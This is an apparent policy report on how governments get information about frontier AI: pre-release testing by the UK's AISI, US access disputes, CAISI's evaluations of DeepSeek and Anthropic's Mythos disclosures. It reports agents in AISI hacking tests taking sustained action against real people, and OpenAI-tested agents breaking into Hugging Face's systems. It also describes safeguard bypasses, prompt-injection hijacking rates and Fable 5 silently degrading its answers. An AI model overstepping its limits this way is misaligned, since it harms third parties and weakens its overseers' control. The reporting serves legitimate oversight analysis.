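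An American head start of 30 days would not make other countries' assessments of AI's trajectory much worse. At the doubling time AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete grows by about 16% in a month. The delay matters more for defence. If a company releases a model to the public on day 31, an ally that has to wait for the Americans gets no time to test the model or warn its hospitals before the release.

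### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described a Financial Times report that the company had not let AISI test the model first, although similar American organisations had access. AISI had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model.

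Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for now, and that it was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. The wording suggests that Anthropic did not make the decision alone. The US government had already shown that it was willing to keep foreigners out when it restricted exports of two earlier models in June. People in Britain began to fear that only the US government would get to review frontier models (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

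On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover the models released that week, which would mean Anthropic had withheld models from AISI twice in a month.

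The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber security policy in the White House. The official explanation, according to Stan, was that the US government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. A senior official added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

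The American reason makes some sense for a model that can find unknown flaws, because whoever has it first can repair their systems first. But it justifies a short delay better than it justifies denying AISI access before release. AISI wanted to measure the models, and its findings could help American defenders as well as British ones. If the companies had let both institutes test at the same time, the United States would have lost little, unless it doubted that AISI could keep a model secure.

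Such a doubt had some basis, though the official did not mention it. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident AISI had reported in August. AISI had given AI agents internet access during a hacking test, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access, and began to monitor tests as they ran. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its work.

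AISI therefore could not have run its most dangerous tests when Mythos 5.1 came out, even if Anthropic had supplied the model, though it could probably have run safer ones. Other organisations had similar accidents, and OpenAI has promised to recommend security controls to outside testers who run risky evaluations. Better controls would remove one reasonable objection to sharing models with foreign institutes.

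The US government then reportedly changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the administration, according to a Reuters story published the next day in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters.

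The best evidence for the reversal is the November test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin reported that AISI had a version for this test that OpenAI had not yet released. This shows that OpenAI was willing to share a model with top-level hacking abilities, and presumably that Washington didn't object. It doesn't show whether Anthropic has returned to its earlier practice or whether US agencies still get access first. Everything AISI has published is compatible with US agencies still getting access first.

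The dispute lasted about six weeks, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to the Telegraph's report, and three more models came out in that time. Britain is one of the closest allies of the United States and has the best-funded institute of its kind, so a country with less to offer can hardly expect better treatment.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a Chinese open-weight model, because anyone can download one. After holding back its early results on DeepSeek's R1, it published a full evaluation on 30 September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (the original R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4).

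| Subject | What CAISI found |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| Cost | GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance |
| Hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker |
| Misuse | With a common trick for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
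| Politics | DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often |

This was much more useful to a foreign buyer than the State Department's talking points of April 2026, which cited no tests. The hijacking result is especially practical because any ministry that lets an AI agent read its email should worry about messages containing hidden instructions, regardless of its views on China. CAISI later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models.

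The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek findings as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted. That message was awkward abroad, where American AI is also foreign. It also made CAISI look less independent. The Commerce Department promotes American exports, so a buyer could reasonably wonder whether the department would have published a result that favoured DeepSeek.

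Some open-source developers objected that CAISI had described the models as a security risk despite finding no hidden backdoor or spyware in them. They had a point about the tone, but a model with neither can still be unsafe. For example, an agent may obey a stranger's instructions even though its developer meant well.

A better objection to the misuse comparison is that the developer of a closed American model may already run filters around it, whereas a ministry that downloads DeepSeek's model can add its own. CAISI's 94% figure describes DeepSeek's model without added filters, so it is a fair warning to a ministry that would install the model as it comes but too pessimistic for one with a competent security team.

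The cost comparison was already out of date when CAISI published it. The day before, on 29 September, DeepSeek had released a new version, V3.2-Exp, and cut its prices by more than half. If the new model used about as many tokens as the old one, it would have been cheaper than GPT-5-mini by CAISI's measure. A government that hosts a model on its own computers would need to compare costs differently, based on what it pays for hardware and electricity.

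The AI Security Institute's 2026 estimate is easier to use because it gives the lag in months, which helps a ministry decide whether it can wait for the next open model. It put the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months, based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This doesn't contradict CAISI, which tested older models on a wider range of tasks, but a buyer who remembered only Lutnick's summary would not have expected the gap to narrow.

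### Who can close the channel

A testing institute's report is much harder for a foreign minister to dismiss as marketing than a briefing from an AI company, which tells the minister what it wants to say. When AISI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the same network 12 times, the minister knows that people with nothing to sell observed the break-ins, and can read the conditions under which they happened. A few successful runs are enough to prove that a model has an ability.

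Governments outside Britain still have to trust AISI, and AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. An institute that embarrassed a developer might not get early access to its next model. There is no sign that AISI has softened its findings for this reason, and the Zero Energy results were discouraging for anyone who hoped that defences would hold. But the risk would grow if only one or two companies were still willing to share their models.

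A company can deny an institute early access by declining to submit a model, and does not have to give a reason. The US government can apparently stop access with a request. It did not need a new law in September, because companies that depend on Washington for contracts and export permission have good reason to agree. An institute can also pause its own testing, as AISI did after its agents misbehaved.

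The European Union has a firmer legal position. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to evaluate them, and fine developers that refuse. These powers apply only to models already on sale there, so they do not give Europe early access. They might never have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations.

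## AI companies that brief foreign governments directly

The European Commission's legal powers cover only models already on sale, but a company can tell a foreign government about an unreleased model at any time unless its home government objects. It can publish a document, brief a central bank, provide access to the model or have its chief executive meet a president over lunch. Anthropic used all of these methods for its Mythos models in the spring and summer of 2026. During that period, the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models.

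### What Anthropic disclosed in April

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, and gave a few examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos had also combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the computer.

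Developers had already fixed these flaws, so Anthropic could describe them and experts in any country could examine them. It could not safely describe the many flaws that nobody had fixed yet, so for many of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the string, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can compute the string again and see whether it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by April, but not that the flaw is serious or that Mythos found it without help. Still, this is a good way to commit to a claim without helping attackers, and governments could use it too.

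Outsiders could not check some of the other claims at all. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*, Mythos produced a working attack on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases in Anthropic's own tests. A foreign ministry could not have repeated that test without the model.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations it selected, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and offered them up to $100 million of free use in total. It said it was discussing the model with US officials. It wrote that governments across the world had a role, but it specifically offered help to "local, state, and federal representatives", meaning American ones.

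### How excluded governments tried to learn more

In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Cameron Kerry (2026), a former acting US commerce secretary, recalls hearing frustration from foreign diplomats that only American organisations could take part at first. By May the White House had asked Anthropic not to distribute Mythos more widely for the time being, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*, so the company could not simply add the diplomats' countries.

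Financial officials organised faster than most. Andrew Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 group of large economies. In a speech in New York on 15 April, he said Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". British banks received a briefing on Mythos within days, and the US Treasury and Federal Reserve called in the heads of large American banks soon afterwards.

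Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the FSB began by asking its members what they knew. Tiff Macklem, the Bank of Canada governor who heads the FSB's main committee for monitoring risks, said officials had "work to do" to judge how severe the danger was compared with others, such as the energy crisis. Few of the members could have tested the model, so they were mostly sharing second-hand information.

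In May the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was preparing to brief the FSB, at Bailey's request, on the weaknesses that Mythos had been finding in the financial system's cyber defences. The briefing would be for the finance ministries and central banks of the G20.

The advantage of a joint briefing over a series of visits is that every ministry hears the same account, and ministries without their own experts hear the questions that better-staffed ones ask. But the G20 includes China and Russia. Unless the organisers left them out, Anthropic had to assume that their governments would hear anything it said, so it probably could not describe a flaw that banks had not yet fixed.

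Nobody disclosed the date of the briefing, and neither Anthropic nor the FSB appears to have published an account of it. The FSB has since issued public warnings. MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026) reports that, after its members met in London on 1 June, the FSB said frontier models might sharply increase cyber risks and that repairs, though important, could cause problems if banks rushed or botched them. Bailey wrote in the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), sent in August, that frontier AI might materially change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk.

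The advice about repairs is useful, because a bank that installs hundreds of emergency updates in a week could easily break its own payment system. To plan, a finance ministry would also want to know which kinds of bank software had the most flaws and how long they took to fix. If Anthropic gave the FSB these details, countries outside the G20 have to get them from someone who attended the briefing.

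Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the project's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. It said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws was now slower than finding them. A government could act on this without seeing the model, by paying for more people to maintain old software. That month, Anthropic added organisations to the programme, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

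In the same announcement, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. AISI's tests suggest that OpenAI reached that level early. It is too soon to say whether many others will, but foreign governments can check this forecast, unlike the vaguer one that the Five Eyes agencies issued the same month.

In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos. The EU lost that access within days, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts.

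### The export restriction of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small group of approved partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior US officials about this. On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.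 The company could not check users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The British government, then led by Keir Starmer, spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The refusal looked odd because British testers had helped to check Fable 5's safeguards before its release. But it may not have been a judgement on Britain, since City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials expected any easing to apply worldwide rather than to favoured countries.

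On 15 June Anthropic met Commerce Department officials and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in Washington. On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted in Fortune (2026). These were more than 100 companies and institutions, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), and Chatham House notes that all of them were American. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the restriction on both models, and Anthropic restored them the next day.

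| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of approved partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 approved American organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Approved American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

On 1 July, Anthropic was still discussing with the US government which foreign partners could have Mythos 5, so foreign governments did not regain full access that day. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only around the time of the autumn dispute over Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

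### Washington's reasons

US officials worried that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other hostile countries could misuse the most capable models. The Amazon report suggested that Fable 5's safeguards would not reliably stop them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* says unauthorised access to restricted models was reportedly another reason.

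Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. If this is right, the order denied allies an ability that anyone in China already had. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and its argument does not address the worry about unauthorised access. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

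Without a detailed explanation, allies could not tell whether the US government had issued the order because the model was dangerous or because of its dispute with Anthropic. A government that favours light regulation and wants to export American AI does not lightly shut down a leading American product, so perhaps it knew something alarming about what the models could do. But *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (The National, 2026) reported that Trump had also called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke", and the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

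### The allies' objections

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said two days after the order that the lesson was to avoid depending on a few American suppliers. Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, quote him as saying that nobody had done anything wrong so far, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this". Carney, a former central banker, also compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, when trouble at a few banks spread to others linked to them.

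The French president, Emmanuel Macron, thought it was good that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but called the order "strictly nationalist", according to WOKV. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed out that armed forces now use the most capable models in drones and cyber security, so a cut-off affects defence as well as business.

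These objections mostly concern supply. Chatham House also argues that keeping allies and their testing institutes away from the models weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. The order stopped foreigners from using the models but did not stop Anthropic from talking about them, so foreign governments could still hear the company's claims but had lost the best way to check them.

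Export experts told Reuters that customers use these models remotely and nothing physically leaves the country, so the Commerce Department may not have had the legal power to issue the order. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after a request rather than an order.

### The lunch at Evian

Five days into the shutdown, the heads of 11 AI and technology companies talked for more than two hours over lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in the French resort of Evian. John Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, writes that G7 leaders had held only one such formal session with business executives before, in 2011. He also thinks that none of the leaders was an AI expert and that all knew very little about recent developments. The lunch was therefore a rare chance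 for the companies to explain what their models could do.

The best-known guests were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Meta's head of AI also attended, as did the chiefs of Salesforce, Mistral, Canada's Cohere, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia. Trump brought the secretaries of state and the treasury, along with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who was therefore at the same lunch as Amodei.

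The press could not attend, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed some of what the three best-known guests said. Hassabis told the leaders that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity", a term for the point when technology advances too fast for anyone to predict what follows. Altman said he expected systems far more powerful than today's. Amodei urged the democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter" over advanced AI.

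These remarks were weak assessments of AI's trajectory. Leaders who already believed that AI was advancing quickly would have agreed with them, but sceptics would have taken them as a sales pitch. As far as is publicly known, nobody presented test results, explained what Mythos had found or gave a date by which a particular ability would arrive. Private conversations may have been more informative. Altman met many of the leaders separately, and they repeatedly told him that they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners.

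The chiefs were more specific about institutions. Altman proposed an international forum that would set standards for testing, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and help countries cooperate. Hassabis wanted the United States to lead a standards body that worked closely with other democracies. Altman also told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine".

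Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, was warier. He told Politico that owning and enforcing standards is a way for American companies to become unassailable abroad (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026). Mensch has an interest too, since Mistral sells an alternative to American AI, but OpenAI's own account of the lunch supports his concern. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the United States would lead the process and that standards could help to ensure "continued access to the frontier models". A country that had just lost access to Fable 5 could reasonably take this to mean that it should accept American standards or risk losing access again.

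Mensch said nobody at the table raised the shutdown directly. The Europeans had decided beforehand to avoid it and seek recognition as "trusted partners". The leaders discussed a scheme under which approved countries or companies could use advanced American models for cyber defence, but did not settle its terms.

The G7 leaders adopted nine joint statements at the summit, none mainly about AI. In one paragraph of the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI with financial supervisors and technology companies. They also asked the G7's group of cyber security experts to share more information about frontier models. Macron went further in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), saying the leaders had agreed to build a platform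 where democracies could set common standards and share what they learned about threats. Ministers were due to meet in September to finish the plan.

The request to the cyber experts may have been the most useful result, because they could understand a technical report and would still be in their jobs after the summit. But they can share only what their governments know, and in June most of those governments had lost access to the newest models.

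### Four ways for a company to inform a government

| Form | What the government gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System card | A public report on a model's abilities, safety tests and known problems | The company chooses the tests and what to leave out |
| Private briefing | Details too sensitive to publish, and answers to questions | The government usually can't check the answers |
| Hands-on access | Results on tasks that the government chooses | The company or its home government can end it |
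| Partnership programme | Regular contact, products and sometimes data centres | The government becomes a customer as well as a listener |

A system card reaches the most governments, but it takes a specialist to see what it leaves out. Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview even though it was not selling the model to the public, so testing institutes in Nairobi and London could read it on the same day.

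A private briefing suits a government that knows what to ask. The company can say which flaws it has not fixed, what its next model does better or how confident its researchers are. Its staff may also speak more frankly when nobody will quote them. But it is hard to hold them to what they said, and a minister who was not there gets only a colleague's notes.

Hands-on access gives the best evidence, but only if the government knows what it is testing. On 11 June Anthropic apologised because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users whom the company suspected of trying to copy its technology. A foreign testing team that sends thousands of systematic questions may look like it is trying to copy the model, and could then underestimate Fable 5 without finding out why. Since July, Fable 5 has also passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic tells the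 user when this happens, but a careless tester could still record Opus 4.8's answer as Fable 5's. Governments should therefore ask the company to confirm in writing which model and filters they are testing.

The US government gets a much better arrangement. In the June settlement, Anthropic committed to giving it early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with its testers, computing power, and reports on threats before publication. Few foreign governments could get all of this, but the list is a good guide to what they should ask for.

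OpenAI launched a partnership programme, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025. It offered to help governments build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to local needs and support start-ups. In return, it wanted partners to invest in its expansion elsewhere, including in the United States. Projects in the United Arab Emirates and Norway followed. In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to run the programme. Unlike researchers at a testing institute, he can presumably get a meeting with most finance ministers.

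A partner government learns what current models can do for its schools and offices, and OpenAI's staff have regular chances to tell its officials what is coming. But a minister who has announced a data centre with OpenAI has a reason to believe optimistic forecasts, and may not want to hear that a rival's model is better. OpenAI also coordinates the programme with the US government. The June order covered foreigners wherever they were, so a data centre in Norway would not by itself protect Norwegian users from a similar order.

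### What the companies know and what they want

In early April, only Anthropic could have told a foreign government what Mythos Preview had found. Intelligence agencies and embassies might have heard rumours, but the evidence was on the company's computers. This is the strongest argument for listening to AI companies, even when they have something to sell.

AI companies' interests affect what they emphasise. In April Anthropic stressed how exceptional Mythos was, which justified restricting it. In June it stressed that Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed, had done nothing that a much weaker model could not do, which justified restoring it. Both claims can be true, because Fable 5 has safeguards that Mythos lacks. But each time Anthropic chose the comparison that suited it, and a foreign official who heard only one would have had a one-sided view.

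Commercial interests can lead a company to overstate or understate how dangerous its models are. Alarming claims about hacking help to sell tools for defence, and partners were to pay $125 for every million tokens Mythos Preview produced once their free credits ran out. But a company that makes its models sound too dangerous may lose the right to sell them, as Anthropic briefly did.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because the office regulates them. It also argues that giving the US government early access can help a company win contracts. A company may therefore volunteer less information to a government that can fine it than to one that might buy from it, although the government that can fine it can demand more by law.

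A company's concern for its reputation is harder to weigh, because it gives the company a reason to exaggerate its caution but also a reason to avoid being caught exaggerating. Some independent experts accepted Anthropic's caution as sincere. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, published on the day of the announcement, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the decision to hold back Mythos.

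Even an honest statement may soon be out of date. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to the public. One week later it released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic could say this was consistent with its statement, since Fable 5 blocks most hacking requests. But an official who had told a minister on 3 June that the public would not get such a model for some time would have had to revise that advice a week later.

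## Scientific reports written for many governments

Several groups of scientists now write reports on AI for many governments at once. A government that suspects AI companies of exaggerating can turn to these reports, because the scientists have no model to sell. They rely mainly on published evidence, so a ministry in Nairobi can check their references as easily as one in Paris. But they know less than the companies about unreleased models, and their findings can be out of date within months.

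### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The best known of these reports is the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues. World leaders asked for it at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. After an interim version, the first full edition came out in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France, according to Britain's science ministry, DSIT. The second came out in February 2026, in time for the summit in Delhi.

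Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the project and is ultimately responsible for the text. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, work with a team of more than 30. Staff from Britain's AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. Britain therefore pays for part of the work and owns the copyright, but the writers have full discretion over the content.

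Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team then sends a combined draft to a panel of experts nominated by governments, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept, so a government's nominee can point out a wrong figure but can't remove a sentence because it is inconvenient.

Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries that nominated experts to the panel for the 2026 edition, including China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, as well as the EU, the OECD and the United Nations (UN). Nominating an expert is a weak form of backing because the panel gives only technical feedback. China's nomination doesn't mean that its government agrees with every finding.

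The United States is not on the list, and the writers give no reason. They describe the list as partial, but they are unlikely to have left out the country with the most advanced AI industry by accident. Even so, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft, and several of the writers work at American universities. A foreign official can't tell from the report whether the US government disputes the findings or just preferred not to take part.

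China's government nominated an expert, and two Tsinghua University professors were senior advisers, but no Chinese AI developer appears among the industry reviewers. The writers therefore had less chance to learn what Chinese companies knew about their own models.

The edition covers evidence published before December 2025. The team had also published two short updates between editions, in October and November 2025, one on capabilities and the other on safeguards.

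### What the 2026 edition says

Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged", meaning a system can do well on hard tasks and fail at easy ones. By late 2025, leading systems could answer graduate-level science exam questions and write code for small, well-defined jobs, but a pop-up advertisement could disrupt an AI agent mid-task. Most experts agreed that AI could not carry out a project lasting several days on its own, or do useful housework through a robot.

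The figures on language and culture may be the most useful for many governments. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia. A model's high score in the United States may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would serve a clinic in Addis Ababa.

For progress to 2030, the team used four scenarios from the OECD.

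| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as a useful assistant on a computer | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks that take people a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years |
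| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, and the summary gives no probabilities. This is honest, since experts disagree, but it leaves readers to do the hardest part, which is judging how likely each scenario is. A finance ministry would prepare very differently for the first scenario than for the last.

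The same edition also gives two figures for growth in training computing power that differ by a factor of more than 20. The current trend implies roughly 3,000-fold growth by 2030, but the edition also cites forecasts of 125-fold growth without hitting hard limits, which is what three years of the trend would give. An official who copies one figure into a briefing may not notice the discrepancy.

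### How quickly it went out of date

The next scientific assessment for governments came five months later from a UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Some of the February statements can be checked against its figures and against test results that METR and AISI published later in the year.

| February 2026 edition | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 75% on a set of hard mathematics problems, FrontierMath, by 2030 | The best score had reached 88% by about May 2026 |
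| The best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people just over two hours | By May 2026, METR's tasks were too short for the newest models, and its results above 16 hours were unreliable |
| AI could not carry out projects lasting several days on its own | In tests that AISI published in December, GPT-6 Astra typically worked unaided for 42.6 hours to break into a hardened network |

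The comparisons are not exact. The FrontierMath forecast concerned undergraduate-level problems, while the 88% covers the first three tiers of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours is the time the model took, not the time a person would need. Even so, a forecast for 2030 that is overtaken within months of publication is badly wrong, and underestimating progress leaves governments unprepared.

The writers were not slow. Only about two months passed between their cut-off and publication, which is quick for a work with over 100 contributors. The larger problem is that people go on using an annual report until the next one appears. According to the UN panel, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every 4.6 months since October 2024. If this continues, then for evidence that is *m* months old,

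current task length ÷ reported task length = 2^(*m*/4.6)

On publication day, when *m* is about 2, models can already do tasks about 1.4 times as long as the ones reported. A year later, just before a new edition would replace the old one, *m* is 14 and the ratio is about 8. If the team published an update every four months, with the same two-month delay, the ratio would never exceed about 2.5. Short updates are worth publishing even if they cover only a few measurements.

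Bengio and colleagues used a slower doubling time of seven months, based on a longer period. At that pace, AI systems would go from half-hour tasks to tasks of three working days in about 39 months, compared with about 26 months at the more recent pace. A ministry planning from late 2025 would expect such systems in early 2029 at the slower pace and early 2028 at the faster one.

### The UN's scientific panel

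In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that created its panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Fudan University describes the two as complementary, with the panel supplying evidence and the Dialogue providing a place to discuss policy.

Anyone could apply to join the panel. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* sets out the selection rules, which allow at most two members with the same nationality or employer and require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The United Nations (2026) reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places. The General Assembly appointed the members to three-year terms in February 2026. Bengio is co-chair with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Two members are from the United States and two are from China. The Polish member is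 Piotr Sankowski, the professor who had criticised the American chip quotas.

The members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They first met in March, held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person, and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

They covered more subjects than Bengio and colleagues, including human rights and the environment, and gave more attention to people whom AI serves badly. For example, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A health ministry in the region could learn more from that example than from a model's mathematics score.

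The panel was weaker on where AI is heading. It listed short-term, medium-term and long-term developments without giving dates. Its short-term list included the mainstream adoption of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues had written in February that such systems were already mainstream.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, so delegations had little time to study it. Its web page offers a summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait and said the Dialogue would "begin to turn science into shared action" (United Nations, 2026).

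The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July. Panel members presented their findings there, according to IISD, and the programme also covered unequal access to AI, safety and human rights. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's purpose as discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. Governments that attended therefore did not have to act on the evidence. The panel will take the discussions into account and present its next annual report at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

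The panel can also publish short briefs between reports. It released its first on 21 September, about how AI agents that OpenAI was testing that summer broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions for losing control of AI were present together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

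In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because they define loss of control differently. In February the term meant that people had no clear way to regain control, and people did stop this incident. The September brief covers any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. An official who reads only the headlines could easily think that scientists had reversed their view, when part of the difference comes from the change in definition.

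### Reach and political limits

The UN panel reports to an assembly of 193 states, far more than the 29 countries named in the safety report. The panel cites UN trade officials who found that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The wider membership matters most for these countries, because their diplomats already have a seat at the UN and don't need an invitation to a summit.

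The panel's broad membership reduces its expertise, though by less than its members' nationalities suggest. The United States produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, or 55%, but has 5% of the panel's seats. However, nationality is a poor guide to where people work. Oweke notes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company.

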